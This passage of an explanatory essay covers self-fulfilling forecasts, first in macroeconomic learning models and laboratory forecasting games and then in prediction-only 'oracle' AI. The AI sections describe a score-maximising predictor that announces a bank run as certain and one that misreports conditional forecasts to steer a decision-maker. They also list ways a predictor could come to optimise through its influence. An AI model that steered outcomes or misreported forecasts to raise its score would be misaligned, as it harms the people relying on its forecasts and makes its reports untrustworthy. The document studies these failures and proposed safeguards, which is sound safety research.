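The argument is weaker for a published probability. Under the conditions that make the number of fixed points odd, the slopes at those points alternate between below 1 and above 1, starting and ending below 1. If there are three fixed points, two are therefore learnable, and if there are five, three are. Whenever the intended forecast is not the only self-consistent one, at least two are learnable, so a forecaster can't use learnability to determine which to expect.

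People could learn either 10 or 90 percent on the startup curve, and either 5.4 or 94.6 percent on the saturating curve. The inflation model has only one learnable steady state because once inflation is below the trap, it can keep falling. A floor that stopped the fall could add a second, just as clipping added fixed points to the line 2p − 0.5.

When two values are learnable, a shock can move the forecast from one to the other. Suppose the startup forecast has settled at 90 percent, and a funding freeze cuts the success rate to 60 percent for one round. A forecaster who averages this with 100 earlier rounds lowers the forecast to 89.7 percent, and it recovers. A forecaster who gives the latest round half the weight lowers it to 75 percent. That is below the unstable fixed point at 80 percent, so the forecast falls to 10 percent even though the freeze is over.

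People may well give the latest news this much weight when the shock is unlike anything they have seen. In *Slow Learning*, Christiano, Eichenbaum and Johannsen (2026) assume that an unprecedented shock makes people very unsure of their old beliefs, so they give the first new observation half the weight. A large shock can therefore both produce an extreme outcome and make people react more strongly to it.

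### Slow learning

The formula for the gap also shows how fast people learn. Over many rounds, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to t^−(1 − b), so closing two thirds of it takes about

3^(1/(1 − b)) rounds.

This is 9 rounds when b is 0.5 and about 59,000 when b is 0.9. When b is 0.9, a forecast that is 10 points too high produces an outcome that is 9 points too high, so people see an error of only one point. People therefore have less reason to change their minds after each outcome when their beliefs are more self-fulfilling.

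Christiano and colleagues (2026) proved that b determines the long-run speed of learning in a broad class of models, and calculated it for several standard ones. The table shows how many quarters people need to close two thirds of the gap between their initial beliefs and the equilibrium.

| Model | b | Quarters, by formula | Quarters, in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky prices, flexible wages | 0.26 | 5 | 6 |
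| Sticky prices and wages, central bank reacts strongly to inflation | 0.55 | 12 | 24 |
| Sticky prices and wages, standard policy | 0.84 | 881 | 2,343 |
| Larger estimated model | 0.89 | 33,100 | 89,800 |
| Sticky prices, flexible wages, interest rate stuck at zero | 0.92 | 1.7 million | 2.6 million |

Sticky wages slow learning because unions that expect inflation ask for higher wages now, which pushes up prices and partly confirms their expectation. A central bank that reacts strongly to inflation counteracts this. At the zero lower bound, the bank can't cut its rate when people expect low inflation, so their pessimism is largely self-confirming. In a similar model away from the bound, b is only 0.33.

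All the equilibria in the table are learnable, but learnability is little guide to where the economy will be at any given time. In the last model, the shock lasts five quarters on average, while about half of the initial gap would remain after 10,000 quarters. An extra dollar of government spending at the zero lower bound raises output by $3.95 in equilibrium, but by only about $1 throughout the first 20 quarters while people are still learning. In 2018 the same three economists had used learnability to decide which equilibrium to study, but their later results suggest that people may still be far from that equilibrium when the slump ends.

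Movement away from an unlearnable equilibrium can be just as slow. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues examine a slump that pessimism alone causes. Under one common model of learning, b is 1.03, so people can't learn this equilibrium. But if they start slightly away from it, the formula implies that the gap grows by only about 13 percent in 25 years.

It is therefore hard to tell from a long period of low inflation which way an economy is heading. Bullard had worked on the argument that the trap is unstable and so not a concern, but by 2010 he called that argument a form of denial, because Japan seemed to have settled in the trap. He also noted that the supporting theory was less tidy than he had hoped. In a model by Stefano Eusepi, the target can be the only long-run steady state if the central bank reacts to past inflation, but other versions allow paths into the trap. Bullard's eight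 years of Japanese data count against a quick escape, but they fit both a learnable trap and an unlearnable one that people leave very slowly.

### What the learners can observe

McCallum argued that people could learn the standard solution of the inflation model, in which inflation stays bounded, but not the explosive solutions. Cochrane (2009), in *Can Learnability Save New-Keynesian Models?*, replied that this result depends on people seeing the central bank's policy shocks, which are its temporary departures from its own rule. If people can't see these shocks, Cochrane argued, they can learn the explosive solutions but not the standard one.

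Suppose the bank's rule has a slope of 1.5, and 70 percent of each policy shock carries over to the next period. In the standard solution, inflation is high exactly when the bank has set its rate below the rule, so the interest rate rises by only 0.7 points for each extra point of inflation. People who see only inflation and interest rates would estimate a slope of 0.7 and couldn't tell an active rule from a passive one. On an explosive path, inflation soon becomes much larger than the shocks, and people could estimate the true slope of 1.5 from the data. An individual could therefore learn the explosive solution but not the standard one. Cochrane did not show that a whole economy of learners would converge to an explosive path.

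Evans and McGough answered that people don't need to know the bank's rule to forecast inflation. In their model, people predict it from its past values. They can learn the standard solution whether or not they observe the shocks, as long as the response to expectations has a slope below 1. They can't reliably learn the explosive solution in either case, because it is unstable when their forecasting method includes more past values than necessary.

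Cochrane had anticipated a reply like this. People who only extrapolate from past inflation may forecast correctly, but they don't know that inflation would explode from other starting points. In his view, the standard solution can't be unique unless they know this. Evans and McGough's households don't need that knowledge, but their model leaves out the trap, so it can't be used to dismiss the trap.

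Cochrane also doubted that a central bank could steer expectations by threatening to move the economy to an "unlearnable" equilibrium, because it is unclear why anyone would fear this. Minford and Srinivasan, in *Can the Learnability Criterion Ensure Determinacy in New Keynesian Models?*, accept that people can learn the true model only through the standard solution. But once people understand the model, they can also work out its other solutions. The same problem applies to a predictor that calculates fixed points directly instead of learning from past outcomes.

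Other learning processes can also change which fixed points are learnable. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Arifovic, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe in which people learn differently and the trap is stable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) represents a household with a neural network that learns by trial and error. The network could solve the model under every policy regime considered, including those where the usual kind of learning fails. A developer who relies on learnability would therefore have to know how people and machines learn when they respond to the forecast.

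### Forecasting games near the zero lower bound

Economists can study this directly in the laboratory by paying people to forecast in an artificial economy. Hommes, Massaro and Salle (2015), in *Monetary and Fiscal Policy Design at the Zero Lower Bound*, tested whether pessimism alone could push such an economy past the trap. Each participant was placed in a group of six and forecast inflation and output for 50 periods. A computer model calculated the results from the group's average forecasts, and participants earned more for better forecasts. They had a rough description of the economy but didn't know its equations.

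The model has a target at 5 percent inflation and a trap at −1 percent. The value of b is 0.67 at the target and 1.52 at the trap, so people should be able to learn only the target. In theory, a curve through the trap separates the combinations of expected inflation and output that lead to the target from those that lead to ever deeper deflation.

Hommes and colleagues made participants pessimistic in two ways. They told some groups at the start that inflation in similar economies had ranged from −8 to 8 percent, and gave them a low range for output. The midpoints of these ranges lay on the wrong side of the curve. Other groups received more favourable ranges, but in periods 8, 9 and 10 they saw newspaper reports of experts' gloomy opinions. Participants knew that these opinions had no direct effect on the economy, so the reports could harm it only by changing participants' forecasts.

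They also compared two policies. Under the first, the central bank cut its rate to zero whenever inflation fell below 1.6 percent. Under the second, the government also raised its spending if the cut was not enough to keep inflation above that level, which removes the trap from the model. Deflationary spirals occurred only under the first policy, when expectations fell on the wrong side of the curve. The published version, *Monetary and fiscal policy design at the zero lower bound* (Hommes, Massaro and Salle, 2019), reports the same pattern.

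These results are strong evidence that the target has a limited basin of attraction and that a change in beliefs can push people out of it. A slow return to the target can't explain the spirals, because the random shocks were tiny and inflation kept moving further away. Inflation didn't settle in the trap at −1 percent but fell below −20 percent, and participants' forecasts reached the lowest values the software allowed. As learning theory predicts, the trap was the edge of the target's basin.

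In a similar game, *Stabilizing expectations at the zero lower bound* (Arifovic and Petersen, 2017) found that participants over-reacted to demand shocks and past data, and that many economies fell into severe deflation. This tells us less about a second fixed point because, as Hommes and colleagues note, the shocks were large and their effects carried over from one period to the next. That makes it hard to separate the effect of expectations from that of the shocks, and some of the slumps could have been slow returns to the target.

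People in these games do seem to learn mostly from the past. Kostyshyna, Petersen and Yang (2025) studied central banks that promise to make up for earlier misses in *History-dependent monetary policy*. Participants based their expectations on past data and didn't account for the promise. This is a problem for Holden's proposal to target the price level, which works only if people expect the bank to make up for a fall in prices.

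### An economy with three steady states

*Escaping Recessions* (Petersen and Rholes, 2022) asked participants to make spending decisions as well as forecasts. Seven participants in each session acted as middle-aged households, while a computer played the young and old households. The economy began with a single steady state at 10 percent inflation. In period 16, a permanent cut in how much young households could borrow replaced it with a single steady state in which prices fell by 18.3 percent each period and output was well below normal.

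After period 30, the central bank in seven of the sessions raised its inflation target from 10 to 30 percent. This created two more steady states, one at the new target and one at 16.7 percent inflation, but the deflationary steady state remained. None of the seven economies settled at either new steady state. In one session, forecasts briefly reached the new target and then collapsed. Participants had already seen the bank miss its old target, and they didn't find the new one credible.

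Several of these economies stayed near zero inflation, which is not a steady state of the model. Petersen and Rholes suggest that stable prices made the participants' decisions much simpler. An economy can therefore stay near a value for many periods even if that value is not a fixed point.

Another treatment, which used a larger cut in borrowing and ended 15 periods later, had only one steady state, the deflationary one. Only two of its eight economies had arguably reached it by then. Since economies can be this slow to approach even a single steady state, a failure to reach the 30 percent target within 20 periods doesn't prove that the deflationary steady state prevented them from reaching it.

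In seven other sessions, the bank kept its 10 percent target but could also set negative interest rates. This removed the deflationary steady state, and the economies quickly returned to the target. But negative rates also reduced people's savings directly, which gave them a reason to spend regardless of what they expected others to do. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of removing the steady state, so it doesn't show that removing a bad fixed point works better than announcing a good one.

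### Turning a music chart upside down

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, published a ranking they knew to be false, which most forecasters could not do. In their online music market, 12,207 participants listened to songs by unknown bands and could download them. Once a ranking had formed, they inverted it for some participants, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. They then let new downloads change the ranking.

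For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so the inverted chart as a whole did not fulfil itself. People also downloaded fewer songs overall.

The experiment shows that a false public signal can create much of the behaviour it reports. It also shows that the fully inverted chart was not a fixed point, because listeners' own tastes pulled the best songs back up. The songs that kept their false popularity may have been near a second fixed point, or their popularity may have been returning to its old level too slowly to detect before the experiment ended.

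## Prediction-only AI that must publish a self-consistent answer

In the forecasting experiments, people adjusted their expectations round by round, so where they started limited where they could end up. A capable AI predictor might instead calculate what would follow from every forecast it could publish, including forecasts unlike any it has published before, and then choose among them.

This matters for the proposal to build AI that only predicts, which researchers have discussed as "oracle" AI since at least 2012. Its proponents hope that such a system would have no reason to seek power. But Heitzig argues that when several answers would each come true if published, "choosing among them is an act".

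Small choices between self-consistent forecasts can have a large combined effect. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. If a predictor publishes a probability of an upward move between 25 and 75 percent, that becomes the actual probability. The predictor could publish 75 percent whenever the number is below 10 and 25 percent whenever it is above 10. Each forecast would be perfectly calibrated, and the number would drift to 10 and stay close to it.

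### Searching for the best score

Developers usually train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error or the logarithmic score used to train language models. If forecasts can't affect outcomes, a forecaster gets the best expected score under such a rule by reporting the true probability. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied which forecasts these rules reward when the forecast does affect the outcome.

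In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and the real probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 percent. The table also shows the expected squared error for each of them and for two other forecasts.

| Forecast (%) | Real chance of a run (%) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.2 | 0.078 |
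| 10 | 10 | 0.090 |
| 60 | 60 | 0.240 |
| 90 | 90 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 94.6 | 0.054 |

Retraining from a forecast of 20 percent would settle at 10 percent, because each round treats the current frequency of runs as fixed. A predictor that minimised its expected error over all possible forecasts would forecast a run with certainty, and a run would follow 94.6 percent of the time.

The reason is that the expected squared error has two parts, (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The first part measures how far the forecast, p, is from the true probability, f, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Moving from an honest forecast of 90 percent to 100 percent adds about 0.003 to the first part but subtracts about 0.039 from the second.

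So a basin argument doesn't protect against a predictor of this kind. The search doesn't depend on the starting forecast or on the unstable fixed point at 60 percent that separates the basins. Even if the predictor had to choose a fixed point, some would still score better than others. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no question, the best-scoring fixed point is always the one with either the highest or the lowest probability.

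A proof of global uniqueness wouldn't solve this problem either, because uniqueness helps only if something else makes the system publish self-consistent forecasts. In the first petrol example, f(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p, and 10 percent is the only fixed point. Forecasting 10 percent gives an expected squared error of 0.09. Forecasting zero gives 0.05, so a score-maximising ministry would announce no risk, and shortages would occur 5 percent of the time. Under the logarithmic score it would announce about 2 percent, and the real risk would be 6 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, even when the response is a contraction. Under fairly mild assumptions about how responses vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

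For yes-or-no questions, developers can design a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like. But under such a rule, an error near one probability might matter thousands of times more than the same error near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth.

Ordinary training doesn't directly reward a model for its influence, since it fits the model to outcomes that have already happened. But Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways a predictor could come to optimise through its influence anyway:

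- it searches over possible forecasts for the best expected score, by design or because it learned to
- developers or markets select among models by how well their forecasts turn out
- a model trained on historical data generalises badly to a setting where its forecasts have effects
- developers build powerful models with some method other than gradient descent

A developer who relies on the basin argument would have to rule out all four, and a measured response curve would not help do so.

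### The Predictor and the Scaffold

Bengio and colleagues propose a design in which a Predictor estimates probabilities from a fixed body of data. Separate code, called the Scaffold, decides which estimates to publish.

Training must never favour one Predictor over another because of what its published answers would cause. This rules out rewarding good outcomes and choosing between versions of the model by their accuracy after release. Developers can add later outcomes to the data for the next training run, but must not use them to select the current model. If this works, the Predictor won't carry out the search that led the newspaper's AI to announce that a bank run was certain.

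The Predictor also doesn't have to find a fixed point. It answers questions such as "How likely is a run if the newspaper publishes 30 percent?" The design treats the published number as an intervention, meaning that someone sets it from outside, so it can affect only later events. Otherwise, a forecast of 90 percent would count as evidence that the forecaster had seen alarming accounts, and the Predictor would mix up what the forecast reveals with what it causes.

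For each number the newspaper might publish, the Predictor gives one answer. Together these answers trace out an estimated response function, and the Scaffold looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Here y is the event, x is the background information, Q is the Predictor's probability and Q̃ is the published number. This is the condition f(p) = p, with the Predictor's estimate in place of the real response. Bengio and colleagues add, "Several such fixed points may exist, or none at all."

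When no forecast is self-consistent, the Scaffold can publish the one that comes closest, but this could be harmful. In an example from Hudson, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it, so no forecast is self-consistent. The closest is exactly 70 percent. This is 20 points too low, and because it isn't above 70 percent, these patients don't get the care that would save most of them.

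When there are several fixed points, the Scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues suggest calibration on past data, how closely a forecast satisfies the consistency condition, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. For the bank, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent all satisfy the condition exactly, and calibration on past data does not test forecasts that nobody published. The Scaffold must therefore choose among the three using the estimates of harm.

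The Scaffold also has a guardrail, which withholds any forecast that would raise the odds of a specified harm too much compared with staying silent. Suppose a run has a 20 percent chance if the newspaper publishes nothing. Publishing a forecast of 90 percent would multiply the odds of a run by 36, while publishing one of 10 percent would lower them. This assumes that silence is the cautious option, which it may not be if depositors know that the newspaper withholds forecasts that would cause a run.

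Few people would object to choosing 10 percent for the bank. It is harder to say which forecast about a startup is least harmful when the startup's success would ruin a competitor. The Scaffold makes the choice visible, but someone still has to decide what counts as harm.

The paper's main safety theorem doesn't settle this choice, because it concerns harms that would require the Predictor to make many coordinated errors, and a forecast of 90 percent for the bank contains no error. The theorem bounds the chance that training produces a Predictor that makes such errors. The bound is the product of two quantities that Bengio and colleagues argue should be small, though nobody can compute them directly in practice.

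A further condition on the Predictor limits steering. In the moving-number example, any pull towards 10 must come with an equal pull towards −10, so the Predictor can't drive the number to 10 from every starting point. It can still drive the number to zero, because zero is its own negative.

### Asking about a world without the forecast

Developers could avoid fixed points by asking the AI how likely an event is if nobody reads its answer. This question has a single correct answer because the forecast has no effect in that hypothetical case.

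Heitzig objects that a prediction for a world where nobody reads the answer doesn't apply to someone who has just read it. In the startup example, the correct counterfactual answer is 40 percent. Once the founder and investors have read it, the real chance falls to about 31 percent, and then publishing 31 percent would lower the chance again.

How much this matters depends on the reader's purpose. A regulator deciding whether a bank needs help might well want to know what would happen if no forecast were published, but a depositor deciding whether to withdraw needs to know what will happen now that everyone has seen it. The counterfactual answer could badly mislead the depositor.

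Developers can test counterfactual answers by withholding some forecasts at random and recording what happens. This is usually safer than publishing an alarming forecast to see whether it comes true. However, these tests show only what happens when no forecast is published, not how people would react to a forecast of 80 percent.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

A forecast for the intensive care unit could give two numbers, 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. Both are correct whatever the hospital decides after reading them, which was not true of any single number.

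*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows when exactly one conditional forecast is correct. It is enough that the condition separates the forecast from the outcome. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only by changing the condition, and no hidden factor influences both the condition and the outcome. The chance of the outcome under each condition then doesn't depend on the forecast. If developers know only which things can affect which, and not how strongly, separation is also necessary. Without it, the outcome could respond to the forecast in a way that fits what they know but leaves no forecast correct.

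This gives global uniqueness without a bound on the slope. Investors could react to the forecast as sharply as they liked, because their reaction is part of the condition. Developers instead have to defend a claim about causes, which can also be difficult. A forecast for each level of investment wouldn't be enough for the startup. A confident forecast also makes the founder work harder, so the condition would have to include effort as well as money. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without saying which dish they would order. The predictor could still influence the choice of dish, so the options have to be detailed.

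In a bank run, a forecast affects the outcome through the share of depositors who withdraw, so a conditional forecast would use that share as its condition. It could correctly state that the bank will fail if more than 60 percent withdraw and survive otherwise. But depositors also want to know how many will withdraw, and that question still has several self-consistent answers. Conditional forecasts work best when one decision-maker, such as a hospital, controls the condition. When the condition is the combined behaviour of a crowd, they mostly shift the problem of multiple self-consistent answers from the outcome to the condition.

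Even with a single decision-maker, a predictor can sometimes lower its expected error by misreporting. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which an outcome that someone wants has a 50 percent chance under action A and a 25 percent chance under action B. If the predictor reports both chances accurately, the decision-maker chooses A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it reports 20 percent for A and 25 percent for B, the decision-maker chooses B, and the error falls to about 0.19. The false forecast for A adds nothing to the predictor's error because nobody takes action A to test it.

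Hudson proposes making two predictors compete by scoring each on its own accuracy minus the other's. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action, since that helps both predictors equally. If one predictor understates the value of A, the other can report it honestly, get A chosen and outscore the first. Hudson proves that the decision-maker chooses the best action, provided that both predictors have the same information. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without competition at first became more accurate across the full set of actions, then less accurate, while competing models kept improving.

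This still gives the predictors only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes. The decision-maker could strengthen it by choosing some of those actions at random. It could also pick an action on which the predictors disagree or, if there is none, the action with the best forecast. Hudson proves that under this rule it is in the predictors' interest to be honest about every action, and the decision-maker still takes the best one. But if the predictors make even slight errors, the rule selects an action regardless of what the decision-maker wants.

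As another remedy, Boeken and colleagues suggest estimating how unpredictable the outcome was and removing that part from the score. For the squared error, this leaves only (p − f)². The method requires at least two outcomes for each condition under the same forecast. It can also score forecasts without conditions, as long as a correct one exists. For the newspaper's AI, 10, 60 and 90 percent would all get a perfect score, and announcing that a run is certain would score worse. The predictor would have no reason to lie or to prefer a more predictable world, but something other than the score would have to determine which of the three forecasts it announces.

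### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes publishing a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule, instead of a single probability, so that the system has nothing to choose.

The rule has to allow for readers who narrow the answer down. A founder who reads "10 or 90 percent" might decide to believe only the 90. Heitzig therefore calls a set C strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

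Here f(C′) is the actual probability that results if people act on the subset C′. The published set contains exactly the probabilities that can result when people act on one of its subsets. The empty subset represents giving no answer, so the set always includes the probability of success when the system publishes nothing.

Adding values to a set can only add possible reactions, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest strongly self-consistent set exists, even if f has jumps. The system would publish that set.

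In the startup example, announcing nothing leads to 40 percent. Announcing 40 percent leads to 31 percent, and announcing both numbers leads to about 27 percent. Heitzig assumes that a spread of values unsettles the founder and pulls the result part of the way back towards 40 percent. Repeating this process on a fine grid fills in the range from 10 to about 26 percent and leaves a few isolated values between about 26 and 40 percent.

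The set contains the fixed point at 10 percent but misses those at 80 and 90. The calculation starts at 40 percent, below the unstable fixed point at 80, so the values move down towards 10 and never reach the other two. If the answer had to be an interval, and a spread of values didn't unsettle the founder, the interval would run from 10 to 40 percent.

Heitzig argues that the other fixed points can be left out because a reader who starts from the baseline and keeps revising will never reach them. Like other basin arguments, this one depends on where readers start. If a well-known investor announced a 90 percent chance of success and people believed it, the startup could succeed 90 percent of the time, far outside the published range.

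A wider variant starts from the baseline and every self-consistent number. For the startup, it gives the interval from 10 to 90 percent. This treats all the self-consistent numbers alike, but the founder learns much less from it. If the founder acts on this interval, the real chance is about 41 percent, close to what it would have been without any answer.

The choice between the narrow and the wide set affects what happens to the startup, and Heitzig acknowledges that it is a real modelling decision. People make it once, in advance, which makes it much easier to audit than a choice the system makes for each question.

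The calculation can also grow quickly, because the system must consider every subset of the values found so far. After five rounds, there could in principle be 65,536 values. Restricting answers to intervals can reduce the work to revising a single number, if publishing a range never provokes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the individual values in it.

### Outcomes that nobody has observed

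All these designs depend on how people would respond to forecasts the system hasn't published, though they depend on different parts of that response. The table compares the designs for the startup.

| Design | Answer | What developers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold with a harm criterion | 10, 80 or 90% | the whole response, and the harm from each fixed point |
| Counterfactual question | 40% | the outcome when nobody reads an answer |
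| Conditional forecast | one number for each level of money and effort | outcomes at levels that may never occur |
| Smallest set | 10 to about 26%, and a few values up to 40% | the response to those values and to sets of them |
| Wider set | 10 to 90% | every fixed point, and the response to sets |

Developers need to know less about distant forecasts to calculate the smallest set than to calculate the wider one, which is also why the smallest set misses the distant fixed points. To calculate the wider set, they must already have found every fixed point, and they would need the same search to prove that there was only one.

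A network can estimate what would follow from any hypothetical report, but we can observe an outcome only for the report the system publishes. Heitzig lists this missing data as an open question. Boeken and colleagues make a similar distinction for conditional forecasts, which can be correct for every condition that occurs and wrong for those that don't.

The Predictor could still learn about distant forecasts from other evidence. Bengio and colleagues assume that the mechanisms behind future events also operated in the past. A Predictor that had read about earlier fuel shortages and bank runs might expect drivers to queue after an alarming announcement, even if the ministry had never made one. The developers could also set up toy situations in which the Predictor's own output affects the outcome, and add the resulting data to its training set.

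This is better than extending a straight line from forecasts between 5 and 20 percent. History contains real panics, and a good model should learn from them. But the Predictor can mainly learn from toy situations that its output has effects, not how strongly drivers would react to a forecast of 80 percent. People may also react differently to an AI system that far more of them consult and trust than they did to newspapers and ministries.

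Counting fixed points from the Predictor's estimates can also miss a possible one, because each estimate averages over the curves the Predictor considers possible. Suppose it gives equal weight to the two petrol curves, the straight line and the one in which drivers panic. At a forecast of 80 percent, the straight line gives a risk of 45 percent and the panic curve gives 80, so the Predictor's estimate is 62.5 percent. The averaged curve meets the diagonal only at 10 percent, so the Scaffold would find a single self-consistent forecast, even though the Predictor gives a 50 percent chance that a forecast of 80 percent would also be self-consistent. A second solution appears in the averaged curve only when the weight on panic reaches about 56 percent.

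A Scaffold that solves only the consistency condition can therefore report a single fixed point even when the Predictor assigns a substantial probability to there being others. The developers would do better to ask how likely each possible response curve is and how many fixed points it has. In this example, they would find an even chance of two more fixed points, at 40 and 80 percent.

Developers would then have to decide how far to trust that estimate. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the predictor knows the response function and the people relying on it don't, which seems reasonable for a very capable system. Developers could check the predictor's estimates by occasionally publishing other forecasts at random. Doing this less often is safer but takes longer. If the petrol ministry issued a forecast every week and published 80 percent in one week out of a thousand, it would collect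 about one observation of how people respond to that forecast every 19 years.
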